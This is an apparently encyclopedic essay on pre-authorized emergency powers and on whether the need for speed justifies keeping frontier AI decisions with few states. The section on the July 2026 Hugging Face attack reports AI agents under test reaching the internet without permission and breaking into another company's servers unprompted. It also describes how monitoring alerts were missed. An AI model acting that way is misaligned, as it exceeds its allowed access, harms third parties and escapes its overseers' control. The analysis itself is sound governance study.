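# Pre-authorized emergency powers and the speed objection to broad decision rights over frontier AI

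## What pre-authorized emergency powers are

Pre-authorized emergency powers are powers that a broad body grants to a small authority before a crisis. The body consents in advance because its members could not meet and agree within hours. The authority may use the powers only once a stated condition holds, and usually only for a limited time. The most familiar examples are in national constitutions, about 90 percent of which explicitly provide for a state of emergency, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. Central banks work in a similar way when they lend to solvent institutions in a panic, as does the World Health Organization when its Director-General declares an international health emergency.

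The arrangement bears on a dispute over who should make decisions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. A few companies and governments now make most of these decisions. One proposal is to give many more states decision rights, meaning a recognised say in what may be built, released, restricted or stopped. A country that gets cheap access to a model but has no vote on its release shares in the benefits but has no decision right. The usual objection to the proposal is that many states decide too slowly for a crisis. That objection would be much weaker if a large assembly could settle the rules in advance and leave urgent decisions to a small body bound by them. The question is whether institutions built this way act fast without taking the say away from the larger group, and whether the method would work for frontier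 AI.

A full version of the design has six parts:

- a governing body, such as a legislature or an assembly of states, which sets the rules in advance;
- an emergency authority, a small standing body or a single official, which acts in the crisis under those rules;
- a trigger, the condition that must hold, or that somebody must find to hold, before anyone may use the powers;
- a list of permitted measures, often with a second list of things the authority may never do;
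- a sunset, a date on which the measures lapse unless someone renews them;
- a later review, in which outsiders examine whether the authority had good grounds for what it did.

Few real institutions have good versions of all six. The Roman dictatorship, which most later writers refer back to, had no written trigger and little review.

### The Roman dictatorship

According to tradition, the Romans drove out their last king in about 509 BC and replaced him with two consuls. Each consul served for a year and could veto the other, which guarded against a new king but sometimes caused deadlock. The Romans also had another office, which they filled only in times of great danger.

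*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) gives the standard account of the Roman dictatorship. The Senate proposed that the consuls appoint a dictator. The consuls either made the appointment jointly or drew lots to decide which of them would make it, and neither could appoint himself. The dictator then held vast military and police powers for six months, and his term could not be renewed. He depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. The Romans appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years.

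Ackerman argues that the rule against self-appointment gave the consuls a strong incentive to resist a dictatorship unless Rome needed one, since they would have to serve under someone else. Machiavelli gave a gentler explanation for leaving the choice to the consuls in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*. He thought they would resent a superior less if they had appointed him themselves. Ackerman's reading is more useful for designing institutions because it explains how the rule discouraged officials from declaring needless emergencies.

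Historians have questioned how strictly the six-month limit applied. According to the legal theorist van den Berge, in *Aims and Methods of Legal History*, who draws on the work of Marc de Wilde, six of the ninety-four recorded dictators stayed well beyond six months, and there is no mention of controversy about it in the surviving sources. The Romans seem to have cared more that a dictator leave as soon as he had finished his task. According to a 2022 review of Mark Wilson's history of the office, *Dictator* (2021), Wilson thinks that a six-month limit may have bound the first dictators and then fallen into disuse, as resigning on completing the task became the custom. Among sixty-six cases, he found only one man who tried to stay past the limits of his mandate. However, a dictator could have his task extended or receive a second one, such as holding elections or passing laws.

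Van den Berge cites the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar, who lists seven dictators whose laws significantly changed the structure of government, although Machiavelli believed that a dictator could not remake the city's institutions. The evidence for all of this is thin for the early centuries. Livy, the main source, wrote long after the events and was more interested in good and bad examples of character than in procedure.

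Still, the record contains no reports of abuse before the first century BC. Van den Berge attributes this mostly to *fides publica*, public good faith, which the Romans treated as a legal, moral and religious duty. Formal limits also helped, but probably less. If van den Berge is right, a modern drafter who copies the six-month term is copying the less effective safeguard, and a group of states with few customs in common could not assume that public good faith would come with it.

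### Constitutions and statutes

Modern states have put their emergency rules in constitutions or in ordinary statutes. In *The Law of the Exception*, Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) call an arrangement neo-Roman when the constitution provides for a special regime, separate from ordinary government. Article 16 of the French constitution, which lets the president assume exceptional powers, is a modern example. In their legislative model, the legislature passes ordinary statutes that delegate special powers to the executive. It is then responsible for monitoring how the executive uses them, investigating abuses, and extending or suspending the powers as the emergency develops.

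Whether the limits on emergency powers are set in a statute or a constitution affects who can change them. A government with a bare majority can usually amend a statute, even during a crisis, while a constitution is much harder to amend. That difficulty protects the limits but also makes mistakes in them harder to fix. Among states acting together, a founding treaty is roughly equivalent to a constitution, and decisions made under it are closer to statutes.

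Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) follows the legislative model and has all six parts on paper. Parliament is the governing body and the federal cabinet is the emergency authority. The trigger is a national emergency, which is an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can adequately deal with. The situation must also either endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety on a scale beyond a province's capacity or authority, or seriously threaten the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. The cabinet must believe on reasonable grounds that such an emergency exists, and it must consult the affected provinces.

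The cabinet's powers then depend on the type of emergency. In a public order emergency, it may restrict travel, the use of specified property, and public assemblies likely to breach the peace. It may also take control of public utilities and direct people to provide essential services, for reasonable compensation. It may not use these powers to alter the Act, or to detain citizens or permanent residents on grounds such as race or religion. A declaration takes effect on the day the cabinet issues it and expires after thirty days. The cabinet can continue it repeatedly, for up to thirty days each time, but must first review every order still in force and must ask both Houses to confirm each continuation. According to Courthouse Libraries BC, if either House votes against confirmation, the declaration ends that same day. After a declaration ends, the government has sixty days to convene an inquiry,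 whose report must reach Parliament within 360 days.

The cabinet first used the Act on 14 February 2022, against the truck blockades of the "Freedom Convoy" protests. A week later, the House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151. On 16 January 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal upheld a 2024 ruling that no national emergency had justified the cabinet's decision, according to Global News' *Use of Emergencies Act to stop ‘Freedom Convoy’ unreasonable* (2026). JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) reports that the court also found that the measures for sharing information and freezing accounts breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure.

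The cabinet acted in a day, the elected chamber checked it in a week, and the appeal court took almost four years to hold that the trigger had not been met. The ruling came too late to restrain anyone in February 2022, though it may make the next cabinet more careful.

### Six questions for comparing designs

The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt hold that every emergency constitution must answer six questions, at least implicitly. They define an emergency constitution as the emergency provisions in the constitution itself, which excludes a statute like Canada's, but the questions apply just as well to such a statute.

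| Question | Roman dictatorship | Canada, public order emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What conditions must hold? | A need that the Senate and a consul recognise; no written test | A threat to Canada's security that amounts to a national emergency |
| Who declares the emergency? | The Senate proposes, a consul appoints | The cabinet, subject to confirmation by both Houses |
| Who ends it? | The dictator resigns when the task is done, or after six months in the standard account | It lapses after thirty days; the cabinet or Parliament can end it sooner |
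| Who monitors legality? | No dedicated body; custom does most of the work | Parliament, an inquiry and the courts |
| Who exercises the powers? | The dictator, never the consul who appointed him | The cabinet |
| What powers do they gain? | Vast military and police powers | A closed list of measures |

The biggest difference is whether those who declare the emergency also gain the powers. They did not in Rome, but they do in Canada and in France under Article 16, which makes the other checks there more important.

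Constitutions also differ widely on what counts as an emergency. Some allow one only for war or natural disaster, while others include internal security, economic emergency or simply "general danger", which leaves nearly everything to whoever makes the declaration. Monitoring varies too. Bjørnskov and Voigt contrast the French state of siege, in which the legislature watches the executive during the emergency, with British martial law, in which the courts examine its conduct only afterwards. Constitutions can give emergency powers to people other than politicians. A state of siege gives broad powers to the army, and a constitution could also name technical experts. The powers granted range from detailed lists to "all powers necessary".

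Ackerman has proposed an unusually strict sunset for emergency powers. The executive could act alone for one week, or at most two if the legislature were not in session. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Another two months would require 60 percent of the vote, the two after that 70 percent, and any further extension 80 percent, so a smaller and smaller minority could end it. Ackerman expects the prospect of these later votes to make an executive more cautious from the start.

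### What the design is not

The most common confusion comes from the word "dictator", which now suggests someone who has seized power. The historian Claude Nicolet (2004), in *Dictatorship in Rome*, distinguishes this later meaning from the classical one, an exceptional but regular power that a magistrate received by defined procedures, in a critical situation and for the common good. The later meaning fits the general Sulla, who revived the title in 82 BC after 120 years of disuse, and Julius Caesar, who held it four times, finally without a time limit. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a historical blog series, treats the revived dictatorship as in effect a new office under an old name. Machiavelli had made much the same distinction. He thought the damage came from authority that citizens took for themselves, and that without the title of dictator they would have found another. But Sulla and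 Caesar both arranged to be appointed, and their armies left nobody in much of a position to refuse, so formal appointment does not by itself show that power was granted rather than seized.

The legal theorist Oren Gross has defended a milder form of acting without authorization. He argues that officials facing a calamity may sometimes do better to break the law openly and then let the public ratify their acts or hold them liable. This also differs from pre-authorization, because the public consents afterwards, if at all. Ackerman worries that officials who come to see breaking the law as a virtue will have little reason to stop.

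Pre-authorized emergency powers also differ from automatic rules. When the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, American stock exchanges normally halt trading for fifteen minutes without anyone having to decide. An emergency authority has to judge whether the trigger has been met and which of the permitted measures fits the case. That takes longer, but it leaves some room to respond to a crisis that nobody described in advance. Many designs combine the two by including a sunset, which makes the powers lapse automatically.

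Finally, pre-authorized emergency powers differ from routine delegation, which is also granted in advance but is permanent and needs no crisis to trigger it. Congress has delegated to the US Food and Drug Administration the routine power to decide which new medicines may be sold. The agency can also authorize unapproved products for emergency use, but only after the health secretary has declared that circumstances justify it. The same distinction would apply to frontier AI. Licensing each new model before release would be routine delegation, while a power to stop a model for thirty days on a finding of imminent danger would be a pre-authorized emergency power. An office's good record in ordinary licensing would be weak evidence that it could halt a model well in a crisis.

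## The speed objection to giving many states a say over frontier AI

The speed objection applies most directly when somebody must stop a model at once. People who raise it argue that a frontier AI system could do great harm within hours or days, while an assembly of states needs weeks to agree, because delegates wait for instructions from their capitals and any of them may hold out for a concession. They conclude that the assembly would act too late, so these decisions should stay with one government, or with a few that trust each other.

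### Who makes the objection

Writers usually raise speed as one of several reasons to keep an AI project small. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a single national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. It accepts that the project must choose carefully which capabilities to develop, but says this care should be balanced "with an imperative for speed", because Chinese laboratories are serious rivals and "the race to superintelligence is already on". It proposes oversight similar to the nuclear chain of command, which includes checks but works fast and gives foreign states no role.

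Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, trace the idea of such a project to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They consider the project unacceptably dangerous. Their list of what it would have to achieve begins with keeping a lead over other countries, which explains why its supporters care so much about time, because every week they spend consulting other states shortens that lead.

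Other writers would admit a few more states. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could settle most questions alone, which "allows for swifter decision-making". The note warns that bureaucracy could make an international project fall behind its competitors, and that a project under the United Nations could stall in the Security Council. The principle behind the design, given in the series introduction, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States ran the project from day to day.

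Supporters of a larger role for the UN concede part of the point. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international AI agency but admit that UN processes move slowly, and that "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis". They would start with a coalition of willing states and let it grow. When an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI, she began by saying that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

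Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to think an international body could act quickly. He told a summit in India that the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, especially one able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July he was proposing a forum led by the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

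The US government opposes global governance of AI mostly for reasons other than speed. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, White House science and technology director Kratsios (2026) said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and objected to bureaucracy and centralized control. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the White House also fears Russia and China would shape any global standards. A UN body that could act within the hour would address neither concern, and might worsen the one about central control. A good answer to the speed objection would therefore remove one argument against wider decision rights, but might not change American policy.

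### Why more consent costs more time

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out the general trade-off behind the objection. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, ask how many members of a group a rational member would want to have to agree before the group acts. Call the size of the group *N* and the number who must agree *n*. The member faces two kinds of cost:

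- External costs, *C(n)*, are what he expects to suffer from decisions that others make against his interest. They fall as *n* rises, and reach zero at unanimity, because he can then veto anything that would hurt him.
- Decision costs, *D(n)*, are the time and effort that agreement takes. They rise with *n*, and rise very steeply near unanimity.

The best rule for him is the value of *n* at which *C(n) + D(n)* is smallest.

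Decision costs climb steeply near unanimity because of bargaining. When a proposal needs only a few supporters out of many, a member who asks too much gets nothing, since the others can turn to somebody else. Under unanimity, the others need every member's consent, so each member gains by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock think bargaining costs, including the value of deals that never happen, might approach infinity in any sizable group.

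*The Rule of Unanimity*, a later chapter of the book, argues that if decision costs were almost zero, a rational person would always want everyone's consent. Another later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, adds that these costs are the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity. On this theory, speed is the right kind of reason for leaving most states out, but people who give it still have to show that the time saved outweighs the harm to those states, which may be large. Forethought admits that its list of founding members is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

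Buchanan and Tullock did not write about emergencies, but their model extends to them easily. In a crisis, *D(n)* also includes the damage that occurs while the members talk, so the best rule requires fewer consents, and fewer still the faster the damage grows. A state that holds out can also demand more for its vote, because the others lose more by waiting. However, external costs may rise in a crisis too. An order to shut down a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses in countries that had no vote on it. Whether the theory favors leaving an emergency decision to a few states therefore depends on how fast the damage grows and how much the response would hurt everyone else.

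### Detection, decision and execution

A response to a crisis can be slow in detection, decision or execution. Detection lasts from the start of the harm until somebody who can raise the alarm recognises it. Decision lasts from the alarm until an authority chooses a measure, and execution lasts from that choice until the measure takes effect. If these stages take *a*, *b* and *c* days, and the harm doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^((*a* + *b* + *c*)/*d*) before the measure takes effect.

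Delegating to a small committee shortens only the time needed to decide. A committee of five learns of an attack no sooner than an assembly of 193 states does. Its order also takes as long to carry out, unless the committee can carry it out itself, for example because it controls the computing power on which the model runs.

The next table shows what a faster decision is worth, leaving the other two delays aside for the moment. All the numbers are invented.

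| Time for the harm to double | Growth during a 12-hour decision | Growth during a 10-day decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 4 times (2 doublings) | about 1.1 trillion times (40 doublings) |
| 3 days | about 1.12 times | about 10 times |
| 30 days | about 1.01 times | about 1.26 times |

No real harm doubles forty times, because it would damage everything it could before then. The top row therefore means that nothing would be left to save after ten days. In the bottom row, about a quarter more damage occurs under the slow body than under the fast one, and many states might accept that in return for a vote.

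In the fastest crises, a quick decision is necessary but does little good without quick detection. Suppose that detection takes six days and execution takes one, while the harm doubles every six hours. An authority that decides in 12 hours stops the harm after seven and a half days, or 30 doublings. That is far too late, because the harm is by then about a billion times its starting size. If detection took six hours instead, the same authority would stop the harm after seven doublings, at 128 times its starting size. Even with this earlier detection, an assembly that needed ten days to decide would let the harm double 45 times.

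How much the objection matters therefore depends on the kind of crisis. AI agents attacking outside computer systems can do damage in hours. Harm is more likely to build over days or weeks after someone steals model weights or discovers a dangerous ability in a released model. AI systems that speed up AI research might take months to create a danger.

### Hours: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

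In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The two main accounts of the timing are *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied a longer technical report.

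| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in an earlier test; the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests reach the public internet |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 12–13 July | Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack winds down |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that unidentified AI agents broke in |
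| 19 July | A separate alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI reports shutting down work with the main model's family, then stops all training and use of that model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed |

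Accounts differ slightly on when the attack began. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) gives the date as 9 July, when, according to OpenAI, an agent first broke into an application on another company's platform. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator-level control of several groups of its servers in under 13 hours, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison).

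OpenAI took eight days from 11 July to notice that something was wrong, and a ninth to learn that its agents had attacked another company. It began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, but the last known version of the model family was still running ten days later. Deciding to stop the tests took less time than noticing the problem or carrying out the decision. An assembly that needed ten days to decide would have been useless here. An emergency authority that could decide in a minute would also have been useless if it had relied on OpenAI to raise the alarm, because the attack had ended six days before the alert.

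Hugging Face noticed much sooner. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But it could only defend its own servers. It did not know whose agents were attacking it and could not switch them off. Its defence may not fully explain why the attack stopped, because METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July and could not establish why.

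The alert of 27 June counts against the view that a small group close to the system will decide better. OpenAI's staff had a timely warning and linked it to the agents' behaviour, but they quickly and wrongly decided to let the test continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

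Both companies have since worked on detection. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face now gets serious alerts to a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI is putting much more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning, and wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". No government acts that fast, so in a crisis that lasts hours, the first response will probably have to come from automatic controls and engineers on duty, however many states have a vote. States would matter more if an attack lasted weeks or a developer refused to stop it, but neither happened in July.

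### Days to weeks: stolen weights and late discoveries

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. After a theft, no authority can take the copy back, but governments can still warn likely targets, ask cloud companies not to serve the thieves, and restrict the thieves' access to chips. These measures help more in the first days, while the thieves are still setting up the model, than a month later.

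A similar problem arises when researchers find a dangerous ability after a model's release. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it almost at once, so nearly all the delay comes from deciding whether to do so. Withdrawal achieves much less once users have downloaded the weights, and the authorities then have to use the same measures as after a theft.

The speed objection is probably strongest in this middle range, where the harm moves slowly enough for a government to make a difference but too fast for a long negotiation. In the invented example with a three-day doubling time, the harm grows tenfold during a ten-day decision but only about 12 percent during a 12-hour one. Somebody has usually raised the alarm already, so the decision may be the longest delay left.

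### Months: AI research that speeds itself up

AI systems that do AI research could help build better systems, which would do the research faster still. An intelligence explosion is a rapid version of this process. Forethought thinks developers would benefit greatly from being able to pause during one, even for a few months at a time. Another note in its series suggests an international convention that would take effect when AI crossed defined thresholds of ability. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and bring other nations together to draft treaties. Forethought would accept this delay to consult other governments even though it wants an American majority partly for speed. It warns that the plan is feasible only if the countries can reach agreements quickly enough.

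However, a self-accelerating process may not keep to a schedule of months. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first doubling of AI ability takes 30 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The fourth doubling then begins after about seven and a half weeks and takes less than four days. A ten-day debate at the start would do little harm, but if it were held two months later, all the important changes could happen before it ended. That is a reason to consult many states before the process speeds up.

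### Decisions that are not urgent

Supporters of wider decision rights can reply that some of the most important decisions about AI do not have to be made within hours of an alarm. These include whether to build a system far more capable than today's, what goals developers should train into it, and who may have its weights.

Forethought's own voting rules support this reply. Decisions about the system's goals, the release of weights and deployment require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members, rather than a simple majority. The United States could not pass any of these alone. Buchanan and Tullock reach a similar view from theory. They expect a member whom the group could severely harm to insist on near-unanimity and accept the slow decisions that follow. Barnett and Scher would prefer to halt frontier development, possibly for decades, and want governments to build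 the means to do so in advance. A few weeks of extra debate would make little difference to a halt of that length.

People who believe in a race will answer that even the decision to build is urgent, because a rival could pull ahead during the debate. The strength of that answer depends on the size of the lead and on whether the same decision would bind the rival. If both sides had to wait for the same vote, neither would fall behind by waiting. But according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), by May 2026 there was nothing like the coordinated coalition of democracies that Aschenbrenner had called for, let alone an agreement that included China.

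The effect of a slow vote also depends on whether developers may build while the states debate. If they may, the speed objection applies in full, because building continues until the states vote to stop it. If developers must wait for approval, a slow vote delays the benefits of the new system but does not let the danger grow.

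## The case for rules set by many and action taken by few

States can settle much of what to do in an AI crisis long before one starts. An assembly could spend a year arguing over what would justify halting a model, who could give the order and how long it could last. A small authority could then apply the answers within an hour. Defenders of pre-authorization rest their reply to the speed objection on this difference in timing, and some proposals for frontier AI already take this form. Their argument runs as follows:

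1. A rule binds every state for years, while an order applies the rule to one case. Wide consent therefore matters most when states choose the rules.
2. A slow debate over a rule does little harm if it ends before the crisis. A slow order may do a great deal, so speed matters most when somebody applies the rules.
3. Since the two tasks come at different times, different bodies can do them.
4. If the rules are tight enough, the small body can do little that the members have not already accepted, so they lose little by not voting on each order.

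The members can use a demanding voting rule before a crisis because no damage builds up while they talk. A short list of permitted measures and an early expiry date then limit what Buchanan and Tullock call the external costs that a small body can impose during the crisis.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, because a treaty that let an authority do whatever it thought necessary would satisfy the first three and still leave the real choices to the few. The second step also requires the assembly to finish in time, which is uncertain when AI abilities change within months and treaties often take years.

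### Why consent may come more easily beforehand

Before a crisis, a state may not know whether an emergency measure will protect it or harm it. Suppose 100 states are considering a rule that would let an authority shut down a dangerous AI system. A shutdown would spare every state 1 unit of harm but cause 40 units of harm to the state that hosts the system. If every state is equally likely to be the host, each expects to gain 0.6 units (1 − 40/100) and has a reason to agree. Once the system exists, the host knows that a shutdown would leave it 39 units worse off, so it will fight the order.

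Buchanan and Tullock relied on the same idea in their theory of constitutions. People who cannot tell which side they will be on in later votes have a reason to choose rules that treat both sides tolerably.

With frontier AI, however, there is much less uncertainty about where a dangerous system would appear. Only a few countries host the leading developers, and those countries know it. If the dangerous system is certain to appear in one of two states, with equal odds, each of the two expects to lose 19 units from the rule, while the other 98 states still expect to gain 1 unit each. The group as a whole still gains 60 units, but the two states that matter most would refuse to sign.

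The other 98 could offer the two hosts something in return, such as access to markets. A better incentive may be that the rule would also bind each host's rival. In this example, each host would have a reason to sign if it valued shutting down the other's dangerous system at more than 39 units. That is plausible for two governments that fear each other's AI, though they would also have to believe that the authority would treat them alike.

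This consent can also weaken. A government that signed while unsure of its position will be tempted to back out when it learns that its own company is the target. The members therefore need a way to hold themselves to the rule without making it so rigid that it does serious damage in a case they did not foresee.

### Lohmann's central banker

Economists have studied this problem most closely in monetary policy. A government may sincerely promise low inflation, but once firms and unions have set prices and wages based on that promise, it can temporarily raise output by letting inflation rise. People foresee this and expect high inflation from the start, so the government gets high inflation without the extra output. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but such a banker does too little when a bad shock hits the economy.

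The economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a way to limit that drawback in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, the government can override the central banker, but doing so harms the government in some way, such as through political embarrassment or a loss of public trust.

In a simplified version, let *s* be the amount by which output would fall short of the government's target if inflation were zero, and let each point of inflation, *π*, raise output by one point. The government dislikes both inflation and the remaining shortfall, so its loss is ½*π*² + ½(*s* − *π*)². Its preferred inflation rate is *s*/2, and any other rate adds (*π* − *s*/2)² to its loss. The central banker gives inflation three times as much weight and so prefers *s*/4. If overriding the banker adds 1 to the government's loss, the government will override only when the banker's choice would add more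 than that.

| Shock (*s*) | Rate the government prefers | Rate the banker prefers | Cost to the government of the banker's preference | Rate the banker sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small: 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Middling: 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Extreme: 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 4 |

After a small shock, the government and the banker barely disagree. After a medium one, the government would prefer a noticeably different policy but accepts the banker's, because overriding her would be worse for it. Above a shock of 4, the government would override her if she followed her own preference. She therefore compromises just enough to make the government indifferent between accepting her policy and overriding it. After a shock of 10, she sets a rate of 4.

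The government never has to use its power in this model, but the threat still changes what the banker does. Geraats (2005), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, gets a similar result from a related model, and notes that the government could actually override the banker if she were unsure what it wanted. The banker's behavior also depends on the cost of overriding her. If it were zero, she would always do as the government wished, and the promise of low inflation would be worthless. If it were prohibitive, she would hold inflation at 2.5 after the extreme shock, when the government wanted 5.

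Pre-authorization appeals to its defenders because a governing body can influence orders it never votes on. An emergency authority has a reason not to issue an outrageous order if it expects the body's members to reverse it. This influence is greatest in extreme cases, where the members have the most at stake.

An assembly of states would find it harder to make the threat of an override work. In Lohmann's model, a single government with known preferences can step in before the policy takes effect. An assembly cannot reverse a 12-hour shutdown in time, though it can punish the officials afterwards or end a shutdown that lasts for weeks. It would also need a majority among states that disagree, which in the model amounts to a high cost of overriding and leaves the authority a great deal of freedom.

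Secrecy would add to that freedom. In Geraats's model, a government that cannot see the central bank's economic information is less sure that interfering would help, so the bank can go further before the government steps in. If only the officials had access to confidential tests of an AI model, they would gain similar protection from the states they served.

### Tucker's conditions for unelected power

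In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks when a democracy may properly give power to officials whom voters cannot remove. He argues that expertise is not a sufficient reason, because experts can advise in public and leave the decision to a politician. He thinks a better reason is to commit to a policy that politicians and the public have settled on but that politicians would be tempted to abandon.

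Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a commentary by two economists, reprints his full list of conditions. A legislature should give a task to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

- it can specify the goal;
- society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
- there is a problem of commitment;
- people have good grounds to expect the agency's tools to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge its performance;
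- the agency will not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses, or shift political power materially;
- the legislature is able to oversee both the agency and the arrangement as a whole;
- society can give officials enough esteem for doing the job well that they will want to stick to the goal.

An authority with power to halt frontier AI systems would easily meet the third condition, since states that favor halts in general will want to spare their own companies. The fourth is more doubtful, because nobody has much experience of halting such a system across borders. The fifth may be the hardest to meet, because a halt that makes one country lose its lead in AI shifts power between states, whatever the officials intend. Drafters could reduce this problem by allowing the authority to order only short halts, based on a specific finding of danger, and leaving the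 governing body to decide who may build the next system.

Central banks do not meet every condition either. Money and Banking points out that the US Federal Reserve has no measurable goal for keeping the financial system resilient, and that much of the information it uses is confidential to individual firms, so outsiders struggle to judge its work. The commentary supports the Fed's independence but calls for clearer limits on its emergency lending. Confidential AI tests would make an AI authority similarly hard to oversee.

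The list of conditions covers whether to delegate, and a second list covers how. Legislators should set the agency's purpose and powers and most of its procedures, and the agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion. Its policymakers should make decisions as a committee, with one vote each, and serve long, staggered terms. No single politician should be able to fill the committee with allies. The policymakers must also disclose enough for elected representatives to judge both their work and the design of the arrangement.

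Nobody can write a mandate that covers every crisis, so the rules should set out in advance what happens when an agency reaches the edge of its powers but could still do more to contain a disaster. Tucker (2016), in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be “Emergency Institutions”?*, insists that only elected politicians may extend the agency's powers, because the public can hold them to account. The Bank of England, for example, needs the finance minister's permission to go beyond its published framework for supporting banks with cash.

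He adds several safeguards. Officials should try to consult elected representatives before using a legal power in a way nobody contemplated, as he thinks the European Central Bank should have done. Any extension must respect the limits lawmakers meant to be absolute. It must be clear whether the agency keeps its independence while it uses the extra powers or whether politicians will review each case. The agency should also prepare detailed contingency plans, so that fewer crises take it beyond its mandate.

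The economist John Cochrane, in *Comments by John Cochrane*, reads Tucker as showing that crisis lending needs rules even more than ordinary monetary policy does. Rules commit people in advance not to take actions they would choose in the moment and later regret.

Tucker admits that his answer has a problem when the legislature is too deadlocked to delegate power or to act. He would then leave the choice to the elected executive. If even the president could not openly approve the measure, he writes, "We seem to be stuck", and he advises planning so thoroughly that the situation rarely arises. An assembly of states would get stuck sooner, because there is no elected world executive. Its members would have to name a substitute beforehand, perhaps a council of fifteen states that could approve extra powers for a few days until the full assembly voted.

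### Ackerman's escalator

The Roman dictator's powers ended after a fixed term, whether or not the danger had passed. Ackerman instead proposes tightening the limit gradually through a "supermajoritarian escalator", a series of votes each requiring a larger majority than the last.

The table gives his intervals and the number of members who could end the emergency by withholding their votes, assuming the thresholds count all members, present or absent. The last column applies the same percentages to an assembly of 190 states.

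| Stage | How long it lasts | Votes needed out of 100 | Members out of 100 who can end it | States out of 190 who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive acts alone | 1 week, or up to 2 if the legislature is not in session | None | None | None |
| First approval | 2 or 3 months | 51 | 50 | 95 |
| First renewal | 2 months | 60 | 41 | 77 |
| Second renewal | 2 months | 70 | 31 | 58 |
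| Each later renewal | 2 months | 80 | 21 | 39 |

The 80 percent threshold takes effect six to eight months after the emergency begins. Ackerman expects few emergencies to meet it, because modern societies rarely agree so widely for long unless attacks continue. He wrote with terrorism in mind, and thought that a short emergency could reassure a frightened public without leaving permanent restrictions.

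The rising threshold also helps legislators who dislike the emergency but fear looking weak. They can vote for it in the first weeks, when it would pass anyway, then oppose it a few months later on the grounds that they have already supported it twice. In Ackerman's example, the emergency ends even if the vote is 79 to 21 for extending it. A governing party also finds it harder to campaign as the nation's savior when it needs the opposition's votes to keep the emergency going.

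Ackerman prefers these rising vote thresholds to an absolute time limit. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of up to 90 days and a single extension of 60, after which the powers end even if the danger continues. He thinks that officials who still face a danger after their legal powers end will be tempted to break the law. Under his rule, an overwhelming majority can always extend the emergency. After an emergency lapses, the threshold for declaring a new one falls by the same steps by which it rose, so a government cannot avoid an 80 percent vote by declaring another emergency the next day.

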